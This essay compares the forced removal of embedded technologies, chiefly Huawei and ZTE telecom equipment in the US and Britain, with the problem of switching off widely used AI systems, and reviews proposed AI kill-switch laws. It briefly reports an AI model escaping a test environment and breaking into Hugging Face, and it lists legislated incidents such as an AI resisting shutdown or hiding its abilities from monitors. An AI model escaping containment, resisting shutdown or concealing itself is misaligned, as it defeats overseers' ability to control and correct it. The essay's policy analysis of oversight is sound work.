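# What the forced removal of embedded technologies teaches about switching off AI

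## Stopping an AI system and removing it

Governments have several times ordered an industry to give up or repair a technology that much of society relied on. The United States and Britain told telephone companies to remove Chinese network equipment. An international treaty ended most production of CFCs, the gases once used to cool refrigerators, and country after country banned lead in petrol. Before the year 2000, companies and public bodies searched much of the world's software for dates with two-digit years. In 2026 the Pentagon also ordered Anthropic's AI model Claude out of its systems, and in June the US government forced the suspension of two of the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

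Each of these was an embedded technology, meaning that people had built other systems, jobs and products around it, so removing it meant changing those too. This is the main reason switching off a widely used AI system is harder than it sounds, and why the older cases are worth studying.

Stopping an AI system means preventing it from running or responding, for instance by cutting its power or its users' access. Removing it means taking it out of everything that uses it and continuing its work by other means. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records before each ward round. The company that runs the model can stop it within minutes by refusing the hospital's requests. Removal takes longer because someone has to find every program in the hospital that calls the model. It is finished only when the doctors get their summaries from another model or a junior colleague,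 or go back to reading the full record.

If an AI system is stopped but not removed, the result is an outage, because the programs that call the model are still there and fail. A technology can also be removed without being stopped first, through a phase-out in which the old equipment keeps running until its replacement is ready. Most of the older cases were phase-outs. Emergency powers over AI would instead stop the system first, and users would have to remove it while it was off.

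### Four kinds of removal

How hard a removal is depends a good deal on what takes over the work. There are four possibilities:

- In a vendor swap, another supplier's product of the same kind takes over, as when a rural telephone company takes Huawei radios off its towers and puts up Ericsson ones.
- In a substitution, a different substance or method does the same job, as when a refrigerator maker changes from a CFC to another coolant.
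- In a repair in place, engineers change the faulty part of a system that otherwise stays in use, as when programmers widen the year field of a payroll program from two digits to four.
- In a removal without a substitute, people or older tools do the work afterwards, or nobody does it, as when a translation office loses its AI model and the staff translate by hand.

A single order can lead to different kinds of removal for different users. If a government bans one AI model, a firm that already has a contract with a second AI company only has to switch vendors, while a firm that has spent a year fitting its software to the banned model's behavior must also make many repairs. If the order covers every model above some level of capability, neither firm has a vendor to switch to, and both must rely on people and older tools.

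### What "off switch" means

"Off switch" and "kill switch" can mean a company's ability to turn off its own model, a government's legal power to make the company do so, or something much larger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that states would need to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI. The infrastructure would make possible an internationally agreed stop, which they call a "Halt", but states could build the infrastructure without having decided to stop.

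MIRI is mostly concerned with whether states could stop AI. A societal off switch, in the full sense, is the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop AI systems on demand, and it includes society's ability to cope once they are stopped.

Switching off an AI system is technically easy on a small scale and very hard on a large one. In Hall's article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published by Scientific American in September 2026, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, said that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since it can amount to unplugging a cable. He called doing the same worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested designing data-centre chips to stop working unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute. The authorities could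 then stop a runaway system without having to reach it, by withholding the message, but every user of those chips would depend on the signal.

Several of the people Hall interviewed thought that the term "kill switch" misdescribes the task. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and said that companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, found the metaphor reductive, given how many connected technologies are involved. A factory has one big switch because one owner controls all the machines behind it, but no single owner controls all the products that thousands of companies have built on a model, even if one company runs the servers. Vermeer added an objection that better engineering would not resolve. A shutdown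 costs a company money and puts it at a disadvantage to its competitors, so a company with a working switch may still not use it.

Reliance makes this worse. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials had asked exactly that question. It leaves aside whether an AI system might want to avoid shutdown and looks at the mechanics, listing six properties that make any system hard to unplug:

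- rapidity, when a system gains power faster than anyone can react
- imperceptibility, when nobody notices the power or the danger in time
- robustness, when the system has no single point of failure
- dependence, when other valuable things rest on the system
- defence, when it can deter or fight off an attempt to disable it, whether with weapons, propaganda or legal protection
- expansionism, when it copies itself or grows

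Two of these six properties apply to ordinary commercial software today. Engineers routinely design services to survive the loss of a machine or a power supply, so anyone who wants to stop such a service has to find and act on each part. The second property, dependence, makes unplugging a system harmful to particular people, who have a reason to resist because their livelihood or comfort is at stake. The essay compares this to banks that are "too big to fail", and to energy production, where agreement is hard to reach even though the need to act on climate change is fairly clear. It predicts that dependence will be the first of the six properties to matter for AI, and it counts emotional attachment to AI companions, as well as economic dependence, as a source of resistance.

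The argument is an analogy, and the essay offers no measurements. It predicts that the more that people have built around a technology, the longer and more expensive its removal will be, and the more exemptions its users will win. This prediction can be tested against history.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American proposal for a government power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of using that power, through the department's cybersecurity agency.

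The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu pointed to two recent events in its announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). An OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commerce Department had also needed to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the sponsors wanted a power designed for such shutdowns.

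The bill sets one threshold for systems and another for companies. A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company counts if it operates such a system or a product containing one, offers the system to third parties, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. These tests depend on who runs and sells a model, although Lieu's office describes the bill as a duty on developers. A developer that only publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to download would seem not to be covered. The Secretary must update both definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available, so a later rule might cover such developers, but they would still be unable to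 shut down copies on other people's computers.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain four capabilities:

- stopping inference, which is the running of the model to produce answers
- ending users' access to it
- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shutting the system down

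The bill would also require companies to report four kinds of "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of them. One is interference with a lawful instruction to shut down. Another is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A third is a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is "loss of control", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

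None of this applies to events inside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The Act therefore probably would not have covered one of the two events that its sponsors cite in support of it.

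The bill describes a range of measures short of full shutdown. A company might slow the model's output, limit access or computing power, disable one capability, or suspend the system. The last measure on the list is "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system" or to an earlier version of the model. Lieu's office says the Act would "establish" this graduated framework, but the bill provides only that the Secretary "shall consider" requiring it, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary could therefore consider backups, decide against requiring them, and still comply with the law.

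Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to and including shutdown. The Secretary must first determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred; a credible risk of one is not enough. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its operating records, confirm that it has carried out the order, and notify operators and users "to the extent practicable" of the order and how it might affect them. The bill sets no minimum notice period, which is understandable in an emergency, but it means that users may learn of the shutdown only when the system stops.

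A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary has not decided within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ordinary violations of the Act carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at the higher maximum would equal a year's revenue from the model.

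All these duties and rights belong to the company that operates the model and offers it to others. The hospital in the earlier example would have no duty to keep another way of summarising its records, or even to know which of its programs call the model, and it would have no right to appeal. The duty to notify users helps only partly, because an AI company often knows little about its customers' customers. If the hospital bought its summaries from a software firm that rents the model, the warning might well reach only the firm.

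In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted it passed before the session ended. His office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though supporting the capability does not mean being ready to live through a shutdown.

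### The British amendments

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause that would add a similar power to a government bill on cyber security, with backing from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), published in the UK Parliament's record, would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

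The American bill is directed at the company behind the model, while Sobel's clause applies to the data centre where the model runs. The clause is also more practical about preparation. It would require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey a direction, keep secure lines to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat. The minister would have seven days to explain a direction to Parliament. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

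The clause deals unevenly with dependence on AI. It covers AI systems that a substantial number of people in Britain can use, or that are available to providers of essential services, so it applies to the systems whose loss would do the most harm. It lists "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services" among the catastrophes that would justify a shutdown, but a shutdown could itself cause such disruption. Yet the exercises are for data centres and do not involve the providers of essential services.

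Parliament had taken no decision on the clause by 3 June. The Commons completed the report stage and third reading of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 16 June, and a Lords committee examined the bill on 1 and 3 September (UK Parliament, 2025). By then peers were also calling for a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

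The government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It argued that a British ban on a dangerous model would not help much while people in other countries could still build or use one like it, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a related argument against a broader British law on the most advanced AI. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*).

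The point about other countries is a good one where the danger is an attack from abroad, since closing a data centre in Britain would not stop a model running in another country. It is weaker where the danger comes from a system that British organisations run in British data centres, which a minister could reach. Reynolds's worry is different and looks much like the dependence that *Can't we just unplug it?* describes: a country that needs foreign models has a reason to avoid any power that might lead it to lose those models. One response to the peers' proposal, covered in Kelly's report (2026), *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, drew a different conclusion from the same dependence. It treated British firms' reliance on foreign technology as the half of the problem that a kill switch would leave unsolved.

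The government brought forward its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Consultation and detailed rules are to follow. In mid-November a Lords committee said the bill as a whole fell short of the security standards the country needs, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

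One of the bill's less noticed provisions is relevant to removal. After a serious incident, data-centre operators and certain digital and managed service providers would have to identify and notify the customers it had probably harmed. To do that, a provider needs at least a partial dependency map, which is a record of where a technology is used, what relies on it, and what fails if it stops. The duty covers only the provider's own customers and applies only after the damage has occurred.

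### Five questions for each case

The American bill and Sobel's clause both cover how to stop a system but leave its removal to whoever was using it. Evidence on how removal goes has to come from technologies that governments and industries have already removed or repaired.

For each case, we ask what the removal cost, who paid, and how far off the early estimates were. We also ask how long it took compared with the deadline. An emergency order to stop an AI system allows only hours or days, so a removal that took ten years with a substitute already on sale is a warning. Finally, we ask how anyone found the users. Some technologies can be traced through invoices or seen on towers, while others are inside products whose owners have never heard of them.

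Removal also depends on expertise that may be missing. People who know the older way of working retire or forget it. Few people may understand the embedded system well enough to remove it, and they may be needed everywhere at once. Some use continues after the official end of nearly every phase-out, through exemption, delay or evasion, and a small remainder might matter more with a dangerous AI system than it did with refrigerators.

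## Huawei and ZTE equipment in American rural networks

Removing Chinese equipment from small American telephone networks has been slow, though it looked easy because carriers were only swapping vendors and Congress had promised to pay. The law passed in early 2020. By June 2026, carriers had certified that the work was complete in 53 of 126 projects, and the last deadline is now in May 2027.

### How small carriers came to depend on Chinese equipment

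A rural carrier has to cover a lot of land with few customers to pay for it. Huawei and ZTE, both Chinese manufacturers, sold such carriers radios, routers and switches for less than their European competitors charged, often on easy credit. Federal subsidies for rural telephone service covered part of the bill. A carrier that had bought one company's radios had good reason to buy the rest of its network from that company, because one company's radios often do not work with another's control equipment.

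In 2012 the House intelligence committee advised American companies not to buy from Huawei and ZTE, warning that the Chinese government could use their equipment for spying or sabotage. The largest carriers mostly stayed away, but many small carriers bought the equipment, which was still legal.

Congress passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 (the Secure Networks Act), which became law in March 2020. It barred carriers from spending federal telephone subsidies on equipment that the government lists as a security risk. It also required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, to reimburse small carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of that equipment. A carrier that joined this programme, known as "rip and replace", had to remove all of its listed equipment within a year of its first payment. Joining was formally voluntary,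 but the FCC separately required carriers that receive rural subsidies to get rid of the equipment, and few small carriers could do without the subsidies.

Eighty-six organisations take part, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026), and 85 of them had two million customers or fewer when they applied. Most are local telephone and internet companies. The others include school districts, a university and Gogo, which provides internet service to business aircraft.

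### From inventory to audit

Each carrier began with an inventory. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026), a guide for participants, calls for the make and model of every Huawei or ZTE item, its serial number where available, the date the carrier obtained it, and the latitude and longitude of its site. Carriers could use purchase orders, network diagrams or photographs as proof. Only equipment obtained by 30 June 2020 qualifies for reimbursement.

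Finding the equipment was fairly easy compared with some later searches in this history, because a carrier owns its network. But the inventory was only half of a dependency map, since it left out most of what relied on the equipment. Many of the later surprises came from those missing dependencies.

Carriers next estimated their costs, using either average prices from an FCC catalogue or quotes from suppliers. They could not add the margin for surprises that builders normally include, but they could ask to change an estimate later. The FCC accepted applications between 29 October 2021 and 28 January 2022 and approved them in July 2022. It then set aside an allocation for each carrier to draw on as it submitted invoices. By the end of May 2026, carriers had filed 57,743 claims.

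The last steps take longer than one might expect. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- The carrier files a final certification within 10 days of its removal deadline.
- It has 120 days from the removal deadline to submit its remaining invoices, and can get another 120 on request.
- It files a final spending report within 60 days after that.
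- It then asks to begin closeout, in which the FCC's contractor checks proof of payment. The contractor also visits the carrier, usually at this stage, to confirm that it has destroyed the old equipment.

Even then, the carrier must keep its records for ten years and remain subject to audit. A carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation may have to repay everything it received.

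Small companies have found it difficult to prove that they disposed of their equipment. Utah Broadband admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for keeping inspectors out of two of its premises. Two other participants had finished or nearly finished everything else and were waiting for a disposal company.

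### What it cost

In September 2020 the FCC added up carriers' early estimates of the cost of replacing the equipment and got about $1.8 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. After reviewing the formal applications in 2022, the FCC put reasonable costs at $4.98 billion.

The estimates probably rose because carriers gave the early figures before they had planned the work in detail. According to the FCC's guide, a full estimate can cover new radios, temporary facilities to keep service running, project managers, staff time, suppliers' travel, and sometimes a new tower. Because older equipment may have no equivalent still on sale, the FCC also lets a carrier replace an older mobile network with a 4G one that is ready for 5G. Part of the money therefore buys an upgrade that rural customers would probably have needed anyway. Congress had meanwhile raised the programme's limit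 from two million customers per carrier to ten million, but that explains little of the increase, because only one participant, Level 3 Communications, was above the old limit.

The final cost is still unknown. By 29 May 2026, three weeks after the main deadline, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, according to its half-yearly report to Congress, the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That is 30% of the approved estimates and less than the first appropriation. Much of the difference is probably due to delay, since carriers can submit invoices for months after they finish. But the FCC also mentions carriers that completed the whole process without using up their first allocation, which was about two-fifths of their estimate, so at least those estimates were far too high. Other carriers have reported price rises since they applied,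 so some estimates were too low.

### What partial funding did

The FCC had $1.9 billion to cover $4.98 billion of costs, so it had to follow an order of priority set by Congress. Carriers with two million customers or fewer came first, and each received 39.5% of its approved costs, while Level 3 received nothing.

The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) points out that carriers still had to remove every listed item, even though the programme funded only part of the work. A carrier with an approved estimate of $10 million received $3.95 million and had to find the other $6.05 million itself or wait for Congress to provide it. If it borrowed, it could not expect to recover the loan fees, because the programme presumes that fees charged after a carrier has its allocation are unreasonable. If it waited, it had to pay to maintain the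 Huawei equipment, which the programme does not cover.

Carriers told the FCC between 2022 and 2024 that the shortfall was a significant obstacle to finishing on time. A mobile network is difficult to replace piecemeal because the new radios need a new core (the central computers that route calls and data), and the carrier must keep the old network running until it has moved all its customers.

Dividing the $1.9 billion pro rata was a poor way to reduce the danger, though it may have been the fairest method. Most carriers could start removing the equipment but could not afford to finish. The same money could have paid for complete removal at roughly two carriers in five, starting with those near military bases.

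Congress authorised the FCC in December 2024 to borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed all of it in March 2025. The next month, 33 months after approval, it raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100% of their original estimates. Level 3 received the remaining money, 29.79% of its approved costs, so it is still under an order that the government has only partly funded.

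The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with proceeds from a June auction of radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile networks use. The winning bids totaled $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Most carriers had held their full allocations for more than a year by then, although the article suggests that repayment freed them from uncertainty about funding. The removal still cost the public money, since spectrum revenue normally goes to the Treasury. The US eventually covered most of the rural carriers' costs, while Britain, which ordered a similar removal, left its operators to pay.

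Two carriers ran out of money for another reason. The FCC had put reimbursements to Flat Wireless and SI Wireless on hold during audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). Flat had already destroyed all its Huawei equipment and could not finish installing the replacement. A carrier that obeys the removal order quickly is at risk if the payments then stop, because it can no longer go back to its old network.

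### How long it took

Under the original rules, carriers approved in July 2022 had a year to obtain their first payment and another year to do the work, so all of them should have finished by July 2024. The law lets the FCC extend a carrier's term by up to six months if the delay is not the carrier's fault. By October 2023 it was granting these extensions in batches (Open Legal Blog Archive, *FCC Grants Batch of Reimbursement Program Completion Deadline Extension Requests*, 2023). When the FCC first paid out the new funding on 8 May 2025, it started a new one-year term for every smaller carrier still doing the work.

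As the new deadline approached, the FCC became stricter. On 31 March 2026 it refused extension requests from WorldCell Solutions and the Waxahachie school district in Texas. The school district had blamed a worldwide shortage of memory chips without explaining how the shortage prevented it from finishing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026). The programme does not pay for removal work done after the deadline, so a refusal is expensive. But the FCC allowed both to apply again, and WorldCell reapplied in April with a more detailed account of the same chip shortage and received an extension.

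WorldCell's extension was one of 27 that the FCC granted on 1 May, a week before the deadline. The extensions covered 65 applications, 22 of them from Viaero Wireless, and most ran to 8 November. The FCC's order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), gives the strongest reason for each: late supplies for 13 carriers, permits for seven, weather for three, access to customers' premises for two, and the hold on payments for two.

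The details help to explain why a one-year term was unrealistic for some of these places:

- Union Telephone had 115 sites on federal, tribal or other government land. A permit there typically took 15 months, and in one case 51, and federal permits often allowed work for only three months a year or less.
- TelAlaska depended on barges that run from about May to September and can take six weeks to arrive. Copper Valley Wireless, also in Alaska, had to fly materials to tower sites by helicopter when the weather allowed.
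- Pine Belt Cellular could not work on one tower because of a migratory bird's nest, which the tower's owner did not expect to remove until September.
- New Wave, in central Illinois, received its equipment late and then could not find a qualified crew to climb its towers, because federal broadband programmes had hired so many of them.

Viaero called the lack of qualified workers a primary cause of its delay. The shared deadline made the shortage worse because carriers across the country needed the same specialists at the same time. AI also added to the competition for parts. Viaero said demand from data centres had lengthened the wait for power distribution units, and another carrier, NfinityLink, later reported that data-centre construction could delay its core equipment by up to 12 months.

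In the May order, the FCC wrote that it expected no further extensions to be necessary. But on 10 June it gave four other rural carriers more time, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. In September it gave second extensions to four of the original 27, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026). NfinityLink, which had also suffered a ransomware attack, now has until 8 March 2027. Level 3, which received its money later, has until 27 May 2027.

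The FCC's last two reports to Congress allow a comparison of progress:

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects certified as finished | 13 of 126 | 53 of 126 |
| Share finished, by the FCC's estimate | 21% | 42% |
| Closeouts completed | 7 | 12 |
| Claims approved | $1.34 billion | $1.49 billion |

The number of certified projects quadrupled in six months, but the number of finished projects only about doubled. In December, many carriers had told the FCC that they were done but had not yet certified completion. Some had certified before the new money arrived and had to certify again after spending it on further work. Certification lags well behind the work, so it is a poor measure of how much equipment remains. The next report is due in mid-December 2026.

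Even the certification count overstates the security problem, because a project counts as finished only when the carrier has removed the old equipment, disposed of it and installed the replacement. At least five of the carriers that received extensions in May had already removed all their Chinese equipment. Nemont Telephone, for example, had also disposed of it but still needed months to install and test the new network. Others were much further behind. Viaero promised to remove all its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026, seven weeks after its extended deadline.

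In the June report, 35% of carriers complained of late supplies, up from 17% in December, and 15% complained of a shortage of workers, up from 9%. Carriers stop filing updates once they certify, so the later figures come increasingly from those with the hardest projects and do not necessarily mean that conditions had worsened.

### Why a swap of radios spread through the network

Installing the new equipment often required changing something else first, so the work was more complicated than the programme's popular name, "rip and replace", suggests.

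Engineers have to check whether a tower can carry the new antennas. If it can't and they cannot reinforce it, the carrier may need a new tower. Northern Michigan University had three towers left to build when its steel supplier delayed delivery by two or three months. Every other supplier the university asked offered a later date.

Pine Telephone began installing a new core router in January 2026 and found that the model its supplier had specified did not work with its network. A replacement would not arrive until the end of May, and the carrier needed another ten weeks after that to tune the system. Equipment from companies other than Huawei and ZTE can also become useless if it does not work with the new network, and the programme may pay to replace that too.

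Customers' devices were another obstacle. Point Broadband had Huawei equipment in the homes and offices of 1,500 customers, and had to arrange a visit with each one to replace it before removing the routers at its own sites. Plateau Telecommunications needed 3,000 new customer devices, but its supplier stopped making them and it had to start again with a different company. Customers whose handsets work only on an old type of network need new ones when the carrier upgrades, but the programme does not pay to replace handsets from makers other than Huawei and ZTE.

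Gogo's new network for aircraft cannot operate while the old one is running, so the company has to switch the whole country over at once. It first needs the final software from a supplier that was already many months late. Then it has to run flight tests, get certification from the aviation regulator and get new software onto customers' aircraft, and the old network has to stay on until all of this is done.

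Viaero explained that a crew cannot start on a tower until every item has arrived, so a few late antennas can delay work on several towers. A plan that gives each item its own delivery date and assumes that the work proceeds in parallel will therefore underestimate the time needed.

The same thing could happen with AI models. A list of every program that calls a model is the equivalent of the carriers' inventory. To estimate how long removal would take, a company also has to know which of those programs depend on each other and which ones its customers would have to change themselves.

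### Whether the threat justified the expense

The case for removal rests on what the equipment could do. Makers of network equipment normally supply its software updates too, so a router that passes inspection today could behave differently after the next update. China's intelligence law requires Chinese companies to help the state's intelligence services when asked. Some of the networks are also in sensitive places. Viaero and Union serve parts of the region of Colorado, Nebraska and Wyoming where the US Air Force keeps nuclear missiles. Inspectors could not be sure that every device was free of hidden weaknesses, and removal takes several years, so it would be too late to begin once a conflict had started. On this view, it is reasonable to spend $5 billion to guard against these risks.

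Huawei and ZTE deny that they would spy for the Chinese government, and the public case against them depends more on what could happen than on any published attack through a rural carrier. Replacing their equipment also leaves attackers other ways into American networks. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into several of the country's largest carriers, which had mostly bought their equipment from other makers.

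The more damaging criticism is of how Congress handled the removal. It left carriers with 39.5% of the money for 33 months while the equipment went on carrying calls near those missile sites, which is hard to excuse if the danger was urgent. If it wasn't, Congress could have given carriers longer terms from the start, fitted to building seasons and permits, and they might have paid less for rushed work. The Competitive Carriers Association, which represents many smaller carriers, warned in February 2026 that even the reset deadline might disrupt rural service.

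Full funding from the start would have saved time, but probably wouldn't have prevented every delay. A year after the carriers had their money, fewer than half the projects were certified as finished, and the rest were held up mostly by waits for steel, chips, permits and crews. Some of that delay came from starting late, since carriers that could have ordered parts in 2022 were competing with data centres for them by 2026.

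The government could at any time have ordered carriers to switch the equipment off. It never did, because many of their customers would have lost telephone service, including emergency calls. So the equipment stayed in use, and the risk remained, until carriers replaced it.

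## Huawei equipment in British and European networks

In Britain, unlike in the United States, operators had to pay for removing Huawei equipment themselves, but the government gave them until the end of 2027, more than seven years after it announced the ban. It set an earlier deadline for the core of the network, where the risk was greater, than for the radios on masts. BT narrowly missed the core deadline. Germany agreed a narrower removal with its operators and is now considering a wider one. The European Union is negotiating a law that could make removal compulsory in all member states.

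### From a cap to a ban

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could stay in 5G networks, provided that operators kept its equipment out of the core and used it for no more than 35% of the rest of the network. The government reversed that decision within six months, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical adviser, doubted that it could vouch for the new versions.

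Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, announced the ban to the Commons on 14 July 2020. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. BT and Vodafone had said they would need at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*, and the government gave them more than seven.

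The ban was imposed because sanctions had made Huawei's future products harder to check. The sanctions did not change the radios already on the masts, so ending purchases quickly and removing installed equipment slowly made sense.

At first ministers had no legal power to enforce any of this. Parliament provided one in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, and in October 2022 the government sent binding directions to 35 companies. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* gives the main requirements:

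- no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks, with immediate effect
- no Huawei equipment at sites significant to national security after 28 January 2023
- no more than 35% Huawei equipment in full-fibre access networks, the optical lines that reach homes and offices, by 31 October 2023
- no Huawei equipment in the network core after 31 December 2023
- no Huawei equipment anywhere in 5G networks after the end of 2027

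The UK government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* applies the 35% limit separately to each class of equipment in some parts of the network, so an operator cannot comply there by removing many cheap devices and keeping the expensive ones. The limit has no end date, so fibre networks may still contain Huawei equipment long after 2027, with the government's permission.

### Why the core came first and took so long

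The core of a mobile network routes calls and data and identifies each customer. Someone who controlled it could track customers, copy their traffic or cut off service across the country. A radio on a mast serves only the area around it, so tampering with one does far less damage. However, a malicious software update sent to thousands of radios at once would also be serious.

The core is both dangerous and hard to replace because every customer depends on it. If new radios fail on one mast, the operator loses coverage in one area, but a failure in a new core can cut off every customer. Engineers therefore build the new core beside the old one and connect it to the systems for billing, roaming and emergency calls. They then move customers across in groups small enough to move back if something goes wrong. BT had to move 30 million active customers this way.

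The government originally wanted Huawei out of the core by January 2023. BT said in June 2022 that Covid lockdowns might make it miss that date, and its chief executive, Philip Jansen, had warned that hurrying could cause outages, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*. Michelle Donelan, by then the minister in charge, agreed in her *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment* that the original dates could have disrupted service for millions of customers of a few operators. She asked companies to keep to January "wherever possible" but moved the legal deadline to the end of December 2023.

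BT missed that deadline too. It had moved all 4G and 5G calls and data, over 99% of its core traffic, to other companies' equipment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BT falls short of Huawei rip out deadline with 99% data moved*. The remaining traffic was on its 2G and 3G networks. BT is the only operator that confirmed it was late, though ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024) suggested that several others might have been.

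The 99% figure measures traffic, so it probably overstates how much of the work was done. A 2G phone call uses a tiny fraction of the data in a video. Old networks also serve old handsets and devices such as lift alarms, which their owners have to replace before the operator can switch the network off.

The delay exposed BT to a fine of up to 10% of its revenue, or £100,000 a day. Ten percent of BT's revenue would be more than £2 billion, while a year of daily fines would come to £36.5 million, much less than the cost of the removal.

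### What the removal cost, and whether the warnings came true

In January 2020, BT estimated that meeting the 35% cap within three years would cost it £500 million. When the government later ordered complete removal by 2027, BT said the same sum would cover the extra work, so it expected removing everything over seven years to cost about as much as removing part of it over three. This was an early estimate, and the early American estimates were far too low. But a company of BT's size could afford a large overrun, since £500 million spread over five years is less than half a percent of its revenue.

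The government expected the restrictions to cost the country up to £2 billion and delay 5G by as much as three years (Johnston, 2020, *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*). Part of the cost arose because early 5G radios work together with the 4G radios on the same mast, and the two usually have to come from the same manufacturer. An operator replacing one therefore generally had to replace both.

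The forecast delay is hard to see in the coverage figures, and a delay of three years would be hard to reconcile with them. The government had wanted basic 5G to reach most of the population by 2027, and it said in 2023 that Britain had met this target five years early. *EE's 5G+ mobile network reaches over 80 percent of UK* (Jackson, 2026) reports that by October 2026 EE's more advanced "standalone" 5G, which doesn't rely on a 4G core, reached over 80% of the population. Operators might still have built faster without the ban, and coverage figures don't measure the capacity they could have added with the money they spent complying with it.

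The outage warnings are harder to judge. Nobody has publicly traced a national blackout in Britain to the removal. But BT's starkest warning, to MPs in July 2020, was about having to remove everything in three years, and the government never required that. It chose a longer timetable, then extended the core deadline when operators warned again. The absence of blackouts therefore doesn't show whether the operators were right or exaggerated to get more time.

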